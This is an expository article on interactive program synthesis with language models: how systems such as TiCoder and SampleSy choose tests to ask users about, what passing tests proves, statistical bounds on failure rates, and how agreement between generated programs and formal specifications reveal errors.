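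In a variant of TiCoder, a user who rejects a test also supplies the right output, and the system removes every program that returns anything else. Rejecting the first test in the table leaves B, D and E in the basic version, but if the user also types [1,3,4], only B remains. On average, the user's response to this test gives 1.92 bits of information in the variant and 0.97 in the basic version.

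Asking the user to supply a test's output gives the system more information than asking for a yes or no, but it takes the user more effort and leaves more room for mistakes. In TiCoder's user study, half of the participants who had to supply the output for one test got it wrong. A yes or no also works for tests without a simple output to fill in, such as one that puts an item on a stack and checks that the same item comes off.

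TiCoder ranks tests the same way in both versions, although the best test for one may not be the best for the other. A user who states the output for [3,1,3,2] settles the choice among the five programs at once, because each returns a different list. But this also means that any proposed output for this list matches at most one program, so the test scores at most 1/4. TiCoder would instead show one of the tests that score 2/3.

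The score also leaves out programs that crash. If 98 of 100 programs crash on a test and the other two disagree, the test scores a perfect 1, but a "fail" removes only one program.

A test that splits the programs evenly may also check something the user doesn't care about. If half the programs merge 1 and `True` and half keep them apart, a test on [1, True] would score 1. A test that separates nine programs that keep one copy of each repeated value from one that drops repeated values entirely would score 1/9, so TiCoder would show the [1, True] test first. A user with a list of house numbers would probably answer "undefined", which wastes the question.

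TiCoder can show the user only inputs that appear in its tests. When every remaining test scores 0, the programs agree on those inputs but may still differ on others. TiCoder therefore lacks the guarantee that Jha and colleagues get from a solver.

### How many questions it takes

If every answer halves the number of candidates, the system needs at most 7 questions to narrow 100 candidates to one, because 2^6 is 64 and 2^7 is 128. It needs about 100 questions for 10^30 candidates, which is roughly the number of ways the tiny spreadsheet language can build 25 initials letter by letter. No method using only yes-or-no answers can guarantee fewer questions.

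Some sets of programs come close to this limit. Suppose a shop gives a discount to customers older than a certain age, and the system has one candidate program for each age from 0 to 99. Asking whether a 50-year-old gets the discount splits the programs in half, and the system can keep halving them until one is left.

Other sets cannot be split evenly. If each of 100 programs gives the discount to a different customer and nobody else, a question about any one customer separates a single program from the rest. The system then needs about 50 questions on average, and as many as 99.

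Someone who already knows the intended program can need far fewer examples. If the discount starts after 64, it is enough to show that a 64-year-old pays full price and a 65-year-old does not. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015), by Jha and Seshia, uses the *teaching dimension*, the smallest number of examples that lets a teacher single out any program in a set. It is 2 for the age limits, compared with the 7 questions the system may have to ask. For the program that serves a single customer, a teacher needs one example, while the system may have to ask about 99 people.

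The choice of question matters less when there are only a few candidates. If the five readings of "remove duplicates" are equally likely, a system that starts with the first test in the table can find the right one in an average of 2.4 yes-or-no questions. Starting with "[3,1,3] gives [3,1]" raises the average to 2.6, but a user who wants A would be better off with that test, because a single yes identifies A.

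### Choosing questions for very large version spaces

For a large version space, a system cannot try every program on every possible question. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, prove that minimizing the expected number of questions is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in general. They start instead from a simpler rule called *minimax branch*. For each question, the system finds the answer that would leave the most probable set of programs, and it picks the question for which this worst case is smallest:

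next question = argmin_q max_a w(programs left if the answer to q is a)

Here w is the total prior probability of those programs. If all are equally likely, the rule minimizes the largest number of programs that could remain.

Ji and colleagues illustrate this with nine programs that take two numbers, x and y. One returns 0, one returns x, one returns y, and the other six choose between x and y by making a comparison. If the system asks about x = −1 and y = 1, four programs return −1, four return 1 and one returns 0, so any answer rules out at least five programs. A system that always sets x to 0 and y to 0 or more could never distinguish "return 0" from "return the smaller number".

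*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) studies programs that combine ordinary code with neural networks. It compares this kind of worst-case rule with one that maximizes the expected number of programs removed. The worst-case rule gave the best trade-off between the number of rounds and the computing time per round. This was somewhat surprising, because the other rule also uses the networks' estimates of how likely each prediction is.

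Ji and colleagues developed *SampleSy*, which makes minimax branch fast enough by applying it to a random sample of the remaining programs. It draws the sample from a version-space graph, so that more likely programs appear more often, and uses a solver to find the input that best separates the sampled programs. It draws more programs while the user works out an answer. With a sample of only 20 programs, SampleSy needed 3.6% more questions on program-repair tasks and 0.5% more on text tasks than with up to 5,000.

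An experiment compared SampleSy with a strategy that picks distinguishing inputs at random, and with *EpsSy*, a version of SampleSy that may stop early. It used 16 program-repair tasks and 150 text tasks of the kind people do in spreadsheets. A simulated user always supplied the correct output.

| Strategy | Average questions, program repair | Average questions, text |
|---|---|---|
| Random distinguishing inputs | 13.0 | 4.1 |
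| SampleSy | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| EpsSy | 6.5 | 2.9 |

A typical text task had about 10^25 possible programs, so halving the set with each question would take about 85 questions. SampleSy needed only 3.5 because each answer was a complete output, which can eliminate almost all the programs at once, and because many of the programs behaved alike.

The system also had fewer differences between programs to resolve, because it asked only about inputs in the task's own data, 46 on average, and finished when the remaining programs gave the same outputs on those inputs. Those programs could still give different outputs on a new row. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) raises this objection to methods that reason only over a fixed set of inputs.

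### When to stop asking

EpsSy accepts a small risk of returning the wrong program in exchange for fewer questions. It stops in either of two situations.

The first is when nearly all the programs in its sample behave identically. If the permitted error rate is ε, the required share is 1 − ε/2, or 97.5% for an error rate of 5%.

EpsSy also stops when one program has matched the user's answers to enough difficult questions. Another synthesizer recommends a likely program, and EpsSy looks for questions on which at least half of the sampled programs that behave differently from the recommended one would give a different output. A wrong recommendation has roughly a 50% chance of matching the user's answer to one such question and about a 3% chance of matching the answers to five. If an answer contradicts the recommendation, EpsSy gets a new recommendation and restarts the count.

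Ji and colleagues prove that these rules keep the error rate below ε if the sample is large enough and the program passes enough difficult questions. For an error rate of 5% in sessions of up to ten questions, their formulas require a sample of over 14,000 programs and at least 15 difficult questions, which is more than such a session allows. In the experiments, EpsSy stopped after five difficult questions and returned a wrong program 0.60% of the time, a measured rate that the theorem does not guarantee.

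The bound also assumes that the prior correctly describes what users want. It limits the average error over target programs drawn from that prior, but not the error for any particular user. Suppose the prior gives a 98% probability to keeping the first copy of each value and 2% to dropping repeated values entirely. If the permitted error rate is 5%, EpsSy can return a program that keeps first copies without asking anything. If users match the prior, the program is wrong 2% of the time, which is within the bound. But it is wrong every time for users who want repeated values dropped, and if 30% of users want that, the overall error rate is 30%.

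A poor prior has less effect on the number of questions. When Ji and colleagues made their prior more accurate, less accurate or uniform, SampleSy still averaged between 3.8 and 4.0 questions over all tasks, compared with 4.9 for random choice. The system can correct a bad guess by asking more questions, unless the prior makes them seem unnecessary and it stops.

### Questions about code from language models

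Kobalczyk and colleagues use expected information to choose tests for code written by language models. At each step, the model proposes five tests, and the system picks the one expected to give the most information, treating the sampled programs as equally likely. The oracle then confirms or rejects that test. Programs written after four such questions were more accurate than those written when the model proposed each question directly.

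When the user answers yes or no and the programs are equally likely, expected information ranks tests in the same order as TiCoder's score, as long as no program crashes. The two methods differ after the user answers. TiCoder only removes programs from its original set, whereas Kobalczyk and colleagues have the model write new ones with the confirmed tests in the request, then discard any that fail those tests. A later batch may therefore include the intended program even if the first did not.

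*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) also chooses examples interactively, and uses a language model's probabilities as the prior over programs. It does not restrict the programs to a small language, so it cannot list them all. Instead, it uses importance sampling, which draws a manageable sample of programs and weights each one to correct for how the sample was drawn.

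These methods are limited by the tests they can choose from. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) trains a model to write more informative tests. In one example, a program has to print "bust" if three numbers add up to 22 or more. The model proposed 10, 7 and 5, reasoning that a sum of exactly 22 would check the boundary. A program that wrongly required more than 22 would pass tests with sums of 21 or 23 but fail this one.

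The training rewards a test for separating correct programs from incorrect ones. In one example, the model had written 16 programs, of which eight were correct. All eight passed a good test, and only one of the incorrect programs did. Calculating this reward requires knowing which programs are correct, which the training determines from reference tests. A system that is still trying to find out what the user wants has no reference tests, so it can measure only how a test separates the candidates from each other.

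The format of the question also matters. *Choose, Don't Label* describes Socrates, a system that asks multiple-choice questions. In one example, a user named Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. Socrates shows her options that reveal how the candidate programs differ, rather than having her edit sample photos. It merges the candidates into at most four groups of similar size, so any choice removes a roughly equal share. With four equal groups, each answer gives two bits of information, so four questions could be enough to narrow down 100 candidates, compared with seven yes-or-no questions. The user also doesn't have to read code or work out an output, but the right behaviour has to be among the options.

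### When all the programs agree

CodeT, a system from 2022, also has a language model write both programs and tests, but it does not ask the user anything. According to *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, CodeT ranks programs higher if they pass many tests and ranks tests higher if many programs pass them. This can work well when the faulty programs have different bugs, because the correct programs then agree with each other more often than the faulty ones do.

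Generated tests can also cause a system to rank a wrong program first. The same paper describes a function that should accept two lower-case words joined by an underscore. Of the model's three programs, one was correct, one also accepted a capital at the start, and one also accepted more than two words. Two of the model's three tests were wrong, so the correct program passed only one, while the program that accepted a capital passed all three. TiCoder also ranks programs by how many tests they pass, so before any feedback it put the program that accepted a capital first. However, if the user rejects the test that only the correct program fails, TiCoder removes both faulty programs.

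Agreement is even less useful when all the programs share the same misreading. If a model always takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each value, its programs will agree with each other and with its tests, whatever the user meant. HumanEval's version of the task is a likely example, because the intended program removes every copy of a repeated value.

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) measures how well disagreement between programs reveals errors. If two programs for the same task give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. The rate of disagreement therefore gives a minimum for the error rate, but no maximum, because programs can agree and still be wrong. In the paper's experiments, disagreement exposed more than two-thirds of the incorrect programs, and the share rose as the researchers compared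 more programs on more inputs.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) presents a mathematical model of systems that repeatedly revise their code in response to test results. In this model, ambiguity in the task limits performance no matter how good the feedback is.

If every candidate program keeps one copy of each repeated value, the test "[1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4]" has a score of 0 and expected information of 0. But a user who wants repeated values removed entirely would answer "fail", which would rule out every candidate. The calculation leaves out this possibility because it assumes that one of the candidates is the intended program. TiCoder would still ask about this test if it had no better one, since it stops only when it reaches its question limit or runs out of tests. A system that stops as soon as its programs agree would return a wrong program without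 asking.

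## What passing a set of tests proves

When the questions end, the system has a program that passes every test the user approved. What this proves about the program depends on how the system chose the tests and which other programs it considered. The table lists five claims about the program, from weakest to strongest. In this example, the user wants to keep the first copy of each value (reading A) and has approved [1,2,3,4] as the output for [1,2,3,2,4] and [3,1] for [3,1,3].

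| Claim | In this example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs are right on the tested inputs | The program handles these two lists correctly | The user approved the right outputs, and the tests compare everything the user cares about |
| The program does not follow certain rejected readings | It does not sort, keep last copies, drop repeated values entirely or collapse only adjacent repeats | On some tested list, each of those readings gives a different output from the approved one |
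| The program is the intended one | It keeps first copies | The intended program was among the candidates, every answer was right, and no remaining candidate behaves differently |
| The failure rate in use is below p, with a stated confidence | Fewer than 1% of the user's lists come out wrong | Enough test inputs from a random sample of actual use, with an allowance for any part they played in choosing the program |
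| The program is right on all inputs | It handles every possible list correctly | A proof, or tests known to expose any error the program could have |

Passing a test doesn't always prove even that the program behaved correctly on that test. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) uses "oracle" for whatever decides that a test has passed, including the comparison in the test code. It calls an oracle *sound* if every program that passes a test behaved correctly on it, and says that oracles in practice are rarely sound, because they often observe only part of what a program does. In Python, the list [3.0, True] counts as equal to [3, 1], so an ordinary equality test that expects two integers would pass a program that returned a decimal number and a truth value. A test can also reject an acceptable answer. If it expects exactly 1⅓ and the program returns 1.3334, the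 test fails even where that accuracy is adequate.

An example that excludes one reading of the task rules out only the programs that follow that reading on that particular input. A program that returns [3,1] for [3,1,3] does not always sort, but it might keep first copies in lists of up to 100 entries and sort longer ones. A programmer could do this for speed, since sorting makes repeats easy to find.

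The system can find the intended program only if its set of candidates contains that program. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a report from Virginia Tech, proves that a finite set of inputs is enough to establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set. One input is enough to distinguish a given program from each other program in the set that behaves differently, so a set of N programs requires at most N − 1 inputs.

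### When finitely many tests are enough

Edsger Dijkstra claimed in 1972 that testing could show the presence of bugs but never their absence. But in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that a finite test can show their absence if the rule for choosing tests is reliable and valid. Zhu, Hall and May (1997) define both terms in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. A rule is *reliable* if all the test sets it allows give the same verdict, so a program that passes one passes them all. It is *valid* if, for every error in the program, some allowed test set exposes it.

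The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program passes one allowed test set but has an error. Validity means that some other allowed set exposes the error, and reliability means that the program must pass both sets or fail both. But it passes the first and fails the second, so the program has no error.

Suppose the user wants repeated values dropped entirely (reading B), but the program keeps the first copy of each. The program passes every test allowed by the rule "test any one list without repeats", so that rule is reliable but not valid. The rule "test any one list" is valid but not reliable, because the program passes on [1,2,3] and fails on [1,2,3,2,4]. The rule "test any one list that contains a repeat" is both reliable and valid.

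The rule has both properties only for this error. If the program drops repeated values correctly but returns an empty list for anything longer than 1,000 entries, short lists miss the error, so the rule is no longer reliable. Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledged that the practical value of their theorem depends on showing that a test is reliable, which is difficult without already knowing what might be wrong with the program.

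Zhu and colleagues cite a 1980 result by Weyuker and Ostrand that every rule is either reliable or valid for any given program, so having just one of the properties is no achievement. If no test set the rule allows exposes an existing error, every set passes, which makes the rule reliable.

Testing every statement in a program, or even every path through it, is usually not enough either, as Goodenough and Gerhart show by example. The one-line Python program that keeps first copies has a single statement and no branches, so a test on [1,2,3] runs all of it, yet a user who wants B would approve the output.

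Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, calls a set of tests reliable if it exposes an error whenever the program has one. Every program has a reliable set. If the program is wrong, one input on which it fails is enough, and if it is correct, any set will do. But Howden proved that no mechanical procedure can find a reliable set for every program.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, connect this kind of limit to the problem of deciding whether two programs are equivalent. If a procedure could generate tests that separate a program P from every program that behaves differently, one could decide whether P and any other program Q are equivalent by running both on those tests and comparing the results. No procedure can decide equivalence for most interesting programming languages, so none can generate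 such tests.

For some restricted kinds of program, a finite set of examples can prove that a program is correct. In the arithmetic language with subtraction, no finite number of examples can establish that a program computes x². But if the program can contain no power higher than x², the examples 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 4 → 16 are enough, because three values determine a polynomial of degree two or less.

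Budd and colleagues found a class of programs for which a single test is enough. These LISP programs only take a nested list apart and build a new one from the pieces, without conditions or loops. If every item in the input is different, you can tell from the output where each piece came from. Two of these programs that agree on such an input agree on every input, as long as neither does unnecessary work.

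In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow restricted the problem to control structures with a fixed set of states, such as a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. If two such machines have m and n states and behave differently, some sequence of at most m + n − 1 inputs reveals the difference. A tester who knows a limit on the number of states therefore has only finitely many sequences to try.

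In each case, the conclusion depends more on what is already known about the program than on the tests. The small languages used in programming by example provide the same kind of knowledge, but Python does not, so a claim about what passing the tests proves for a Python program needs some other assumption about how the program could be wrong.

### The assumption that programs are nearly right

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed such an assumption in 1978. Budd and colleagues call it the *competent programmer hypothesis*: either the program is correct, or some program close to it is. A tester then has to rule out only the nearby alternatives. Under this hypothesis, a program P is correct if the tests meet two conditions:

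- P gives the right output on every test.
- Every nearby program that behaves differently from P gives a different output from P on at least one test.

If the intended program were a different nearby program Q, P and Q would give different outputs on some test. But P gave the right output on that test, and Q would too, which is a contradiction.

In *mutation testing*, a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least". For each changed version, the tester looks for a test that gives a different result from the one the original program gives. These tests also catch larger errors if tests that rule out very small changes rule out bigger ones too, which Budd and colleagues call the *coupling effect*.

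The coupling effect, in which tests that catch small changes to a program also catch larger ones, provably holds for decision tables. These consist of rules such as "if the customer is over 64 and the order is large, waive the fee". For each condition, a rule requires a yes, requires a no or accepts either. A small change replaces one "either" with a yes or a no. A table with 20 conditions and 30 rules has at most 2 × 20 × 30 = 1,200 such changes, and catching each takes at most one test, whereas the conditions have over a million combinations. Tests that catch all these changes and exercise every rule distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions.

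The proof assumes that every rule leads to a different set of actions. When rules could share a set of actions, Budd and colleagues found two tables that gave the same results on eight inputs but different results on a ninth, even though the first eight ruled out every small change to the first table.

The hypothesis may not suit code from language models. Budd and colleagues assume a programmer who writes competently and has "a good understanding of the task", but a model may write excellent code for the wrong reading of a request. The usual Python program for keeping the first copy of each value builds a dictionary, while one for dropping every value that repeats might count how often each occurs. The two programs have almost no code in common, so small edits to one are unlikely to produce the other.

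Tests designed to detect small edits to a program may still catch a misreading by luck. A tester needs a list with a repeat, such as [1,2,2,3], to distinguish the dictionary program from one that returns the list unchanged. A user who wants B would reject [1,2,3] as the output, exposing the misreading. But a user who wants the distinct values sorted would approve it, and the dictionary program would pass even though it doesn't sort.

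The available measurements come from old models. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Fan and colleagues of programs that models wrote for easy and medium puzzles from the website LeetCode. Of the incorrect programs, 57% did not properly implement the task at all, and another 19% needed changes in several places. Current models solve far more of these puzzles, but their higher success rate does not show whether the programs they still get wrong are closer to correct.

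The hypothesis is more plausible once the user has chosen between the main interpretations. Any remaining error may then be an ordinary slip, like the card-game program that required a total of more than 22 instead of at least 22. A tool that makes small changes to the code would swap one condition for the other and look for a test with a total of 22, where the two give different results.

### Estimating how often a program fails

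A user who can accept occasional errors needs a much weaker assumption. Let p be the share of inputs in actual use for which the program is wrong. If a tester draws n inputs independently from that use, the chance that the program gets all of them right is (1 − p)^n. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the same model to give the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

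To get 95% confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random tests passed, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many tests. The formula does not depend on the programming language or the length of the program, and the tester does not have to guess what kind of error the program might contain. But someone has to judge every output, and at 20 seconds each, 300 outputs take 100 minutes.

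The 95% confidence level describes the testing method, not the particular program. If testers apply the method to many programs that each fail on 1% of inputs, about 5% of them will pass 300 tests. The share of passing programs that are faulty depends on the share that were faulty before testing. If every program tested fails on 1% of inputs, for example, so does every program that passes.

### Choosing a program with the same tests

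The formula assumes that someone picked the program before seeing any test results. A system that writes many programs and keeps one that passes needs more tests, because some bad programs will pass by chance. Suppose each of 100 candidates fails on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Each has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests, so about five of them will pass, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%.

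A bound that allows for the selection takes three steps:

1. Call a candidate bad if its failure rate is at least p. The chance that a given bad candidate passes n random tests is at most (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn).
2. With N candidates, the chance that any bad one passes is at most N times as large, or N·e^(−pn). This holds even if the candidates tend to fail together.
3. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 0.05. Solving N·e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05 gives n ≥ (ln N + ln 20)/p.

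| Number of candidates | Random tests needed for a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 300 |
| 5 | about 460 |
| 100 | about 760 |
| 10^30 | about 7,200 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of N, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 230 tests. Even for the 10^30 ways to build 25 initials in the tiny spreadsheet language, a computer that can check the answers itself could run enough tests, though a person hardly could.

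N has to include every program the system could have returned, not just those that passed the tests. If a language model writes 100 programs before any test runs, N is 100. If the model revises its code based on which tests failed, nobody can list in advance all the programs it might have written. It could even write one that looks up the outputs in the tests.

The solution that takes fewer tests is to choose the program first, by any method, and then draw 300 fresh inputs. Because those inputs didn't affect the choice, the original formula applies however many candidates there were. If the program fails on one of them and the system repairs the program, the tester needs another fresh set for the repaired version.

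### Why approved tests do not give a failure rate

The formula requires inputs drawn at random from actual use, so two approved tests do not establish that the failure rate is below 78%. Zhu and colleagues call random testing *representative* when it follows the program's real use and nonrepresentative when it draws inputs some other way, such as with equal probability. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the remaining programs disagree, so each choice depends on the user's earlier answers. Its tests are therefore not a random sample of either kind.

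Approved tests are far better than random ones for settling a known ambiguity. Suppose one candidate program keeps the first copy of each repeated value, another removes every copy, and only 1% of the user's lists contain a repeated value. The two programs give the same output for the other 99%, so a tester would have to draw 299 random lists for a 95% chance of seeing one where they differ. A system that compares the candidates can show the user such a list immediately.

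It also makes approved tests almost useless for estimating a failure rate. Suppose every list in the user's data file contains both 1 and `True`, which the program must treat as different values, but all the proposed tests use ordinary integers. The dictionary program could pass 2,000 of these tests and then fail on every list in the file. The formula would have put the limit on its failure rate at 0.15%. EpsSy's stopping rule does not help, because its error bound averages over the programs users might want, not over the inputs a program will receive.

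A spreadsheet user can combine the two kinds of test by answering the system's questions first and then checking a random sample of rows. The result applies to the column the rows came from. If next year's file has a different format, the old sample gives no information about the failure rate on that file.

### Very low failure rates

A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for a list of house numbers, but not for flight controls. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10^10 hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

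Flight software may process ten inputs a second, which is 360,000 in ten hours. To meet the requirement, its probability of failing on each input can be no more than about 2.8 × 10^−15. By the formula for a run with no failures, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 10^15 tests.

Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which six fixes cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but the remaining bugs would show up so rarely that finding the last one would take an expected 340,000 years.

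These results depend on how many inputs a system processes. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. They consider this little help for real-time systems, which rarely receive so few inputs. Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

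Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together much more often than independence would predict, evidently because people working separately from the same description find some of the same things difficult.

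### What agreement between programs reveals

Programs that one language model writes for the same request have even more in common. Valentin and colleagues, whose paper also goes by the title *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what one can learn from comparing them. They define two quantities for a task:

- *error*, E: the probability that a generated program gives the wrong output on a random input
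- *incoherence*, I: the probability that two generated programs give different outputs on a random input

If two programs disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2E, where E is their average error rate. The probability I that they disagree is therefore also at most 2E, so E ≥ I/2. For example, if two programs disagree on 20% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 10%. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing the correct output for any of those inputs.

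If 299 random pairs of programs, each compared on a random input, show no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that incoherence is below 1%. The same formula bounds the error rate of a program that passes every test, but incoherence measures how often the programs disagree, not how often they are wrong.

Valentin and colleagues used tasks from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. For each task, they collected ten programs from each of 16 models released up to mid-2025 and compared the programs on 1,000 generated inputs.

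| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with errors on which the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error over all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Average error when the programs never disagreed | 19% | 5% |

Agreement was therefore a good sign but far from a guarantee. Some of the remaining errors on MBPP may come from unclear requests or faulty reference solutions, both of which Valentin and colleagues acknowledge can occur in such collections.

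Comparing more programs improved the detection of faulty tasks more than trying more inputs did. With GPT-4o on MBPP, going from 10 programs to 50 raised the share detected from 72% to 81%, while going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raised it only from 68% to 74%. If all the programs share a misreading of the task, more inputs won't reveal it, but another program may happen to follow a different reading.

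The result also depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. When Valentin and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.2, the share of faulty tasks they detected on MBPP fell from 81% to 54%. A system could therefore make its programs agree more often just by lowering the temperature.

Disagreement between programs proves an error only if each input has a single right output. If a user wants the elements that two lists share, in any order, one program can return [2,3] and another [3,2] without either being wrong. Valentin and colleagues assume one correct function per task, so their theory would count this difference as an error.

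### Specifications stronger than examples

Neither examples nor agreement can prove that a program is correct on every input, so Lahiri argues for developing a spectrum of stronger specifications alongside tests. *Contracts* are conditions in the code, such as postconditions, that the computer checks as the program runs. *Logical contracts* use languages such as Dafny, in which a verifier tries to prove that the program meets its specification on every input. At the far end of the spectrum, a *domain-specific language* lets people describe what they want so completely that a tool can generate correct code from it.

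Even without a proof, a contract has an advantage over tests because the computer can check it every time the program runs. Checking slows the program down and finds an error only when it happens, but the program can then stop instead of passing on a bad result. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from large Java projects.

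Proofs establish more than tests do, because they don't rely on random samples or assumptions about which bugs are likely. VeriStruct, a recent system, verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data, including linked lists and hash maps. Another, 3DGen, used language models to translate the written standards for 20 network formats into a specialized language. A tool then generated programs to read those formats, with proofs that the programs match the descriptions in that language.

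Such a proof is only as good as the specification. Lahiri gives an example in Dafny, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It has two conditions:

- Every element of the result is in both lists.
- No element occurs twice in the result.

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An empty list has no elements that could break either condition, so a verifier could prove this useless program correct for all inputs. Requiring an element to be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists fixes the specification.

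Lahiri finds such gaps automatically with two measures based on known input-output examples. A specification is *sound* if it accepts the right output in every example. Its *completeness* is the share of altered, wrong outputs that it rejects. (Staats and colleagues use these words almost the other way round, calling an oracle sound if it never accepts a wrong result.) One can use both measures to check a specification before any code exists.

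For the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the right output is [2,3]. The table compares the two specifications on this output and five altered ones.

| Output | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3] (right) | accepts | accepts |
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [3,2] | accepts | accepts |
| [2,2,3] | rejects | rejects |
| [2,3,4] | rejects | rejects |

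Both specifications are sound on this example. The original rejects two of the five altered outputs, for a completeness of 40%, and the corrected one rejects four, or 80%. The corrected one accepts the fifth, [3,2], which is an error only if the user needs a particular order. If any order will do, the corrected specification is complete.

The score depends on the examples. If the only example had the inputs [1,2] and [3,4], which share no elements, the right output would be an empty list. The original specification would reject every other output and score 100%, despite its flaw. Lahiri also points out that the altered outputs need to resemble mistakes that people or models make.

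In a larger evaluation, the automatic measures found five mistakes that experts had missed. The experts had labelled three specifications wrongly, and copying errors had made two others inconsistent. This is good evidence that reading a specification is not a reliable way to check it, although Lahiri developed the measures himself.

The measures require outputs that are known to be correct, and a user can judge whether an output is correct without reading Dafny. For example, rejecting an empty list as the output for the inputs [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] is enough to expose the flaw the experts missed.

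## Experiments with simulated users

Trying a system like TiCoder on hundreds of programming problems would take users a lot of time, so most experiments use a program in place of the user. Each benchmark problem comes with a reference solution hidden from the code generator. When the system proposes a test, the simulated user runs the reference solution on the test's input. It answers "pass" if the result matches the test's proposed output and "fail" if it doesn't. In the variant where users correct a rejected test, it also supplies the reference solution's output.

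In this design, the simulated user's intent is by definition whatever the reference solution does, so its answers cannot be wrong. The simulated user can also answer questions that most people could not, such as what the 100th prime number is. For these reasons, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* describes its results as an upper bound on how much TiCoder could help real users with the same problems.

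This definition of intent is less convincing when the reference solution is carelessly written. For one MBPP problem, a function called `zero_count`, TiCoder's top-ranked test asserted that an empty list should give 0. Of 80 distinct programs, 8 returned 0, 11 returned something else and 61 crashed. The reference solution also crashed, because it divided by zero. The simulated user therefore answered "undefined" and TiCoder removed no programs, although a person might well have wanted 0.

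### TiCoder's results

The experiment used 427 problems from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. For each problem, a language model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests, and the simulated user answered up to five questions. The experimenters removed the examples from HumanEval's descriptions because the model could have copied them as tests. This also made the descriptions less clear.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved for three of the seven models, all now several generations old. GPT-4-32k was a version of GPT-4 that accepted long inputs, code-davinci-002 was an earlier OpenAI model for code, and CodeGen-6B was a small open model from Salesforce. The last column is pass@100, the share of problems for which at least one of the 100 programs was correct.

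| Problems and model | No questions | One pass/fail answer | Five pass/fail answers | Five answers with outputs | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, GPT-4-32k | 67.13 | 81.56 | 83.70 | 85.79 | 87.35 |
| MBPP, code-davinci-002 | 48.25 | 68.42 | 81.97 | 87.71 | 89.75 |
| MBPP, CodeGen-6B | 14.85 | 28.62 | 53.67 | 66.56 | 69.55 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4-32k | 60.72 | 76.10 | 79.49 | 82.54 | 89.02 |
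| HumanEval, code-davinci-002 | 30.49 | 51.66 | 74.37 | 84.50 | 91.49 |
| HumanEval, CodeGen-6B | 11.41 | 15.32 | 29.56 | 48.12 | 43.55 |

With GPT-4-32k on MBPP, one pass/fail answer raised the success rate by 14 points, and four more added only 2. TiCoder only discards programs the model has already written, so the success rate can't exceed pass@100, the share of problems for which at least one of the model's 100 programs is correct. GPT-4-32k wrote no correct program for 54 of the 427 problems, which limited the possible gain to 20.2 points. Five answers that included outputs raised the success rate by 18.7 points.

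The ceiling also explains why code-davinci-002 finished ahead of GPT-4-32k on MBPP even though its first guesses scored 19 points lower. Its 100 programs included a correct one slightly more often. When a user can reliably reject wrong programs, the variety of the programs matters more than the quality of the first one.

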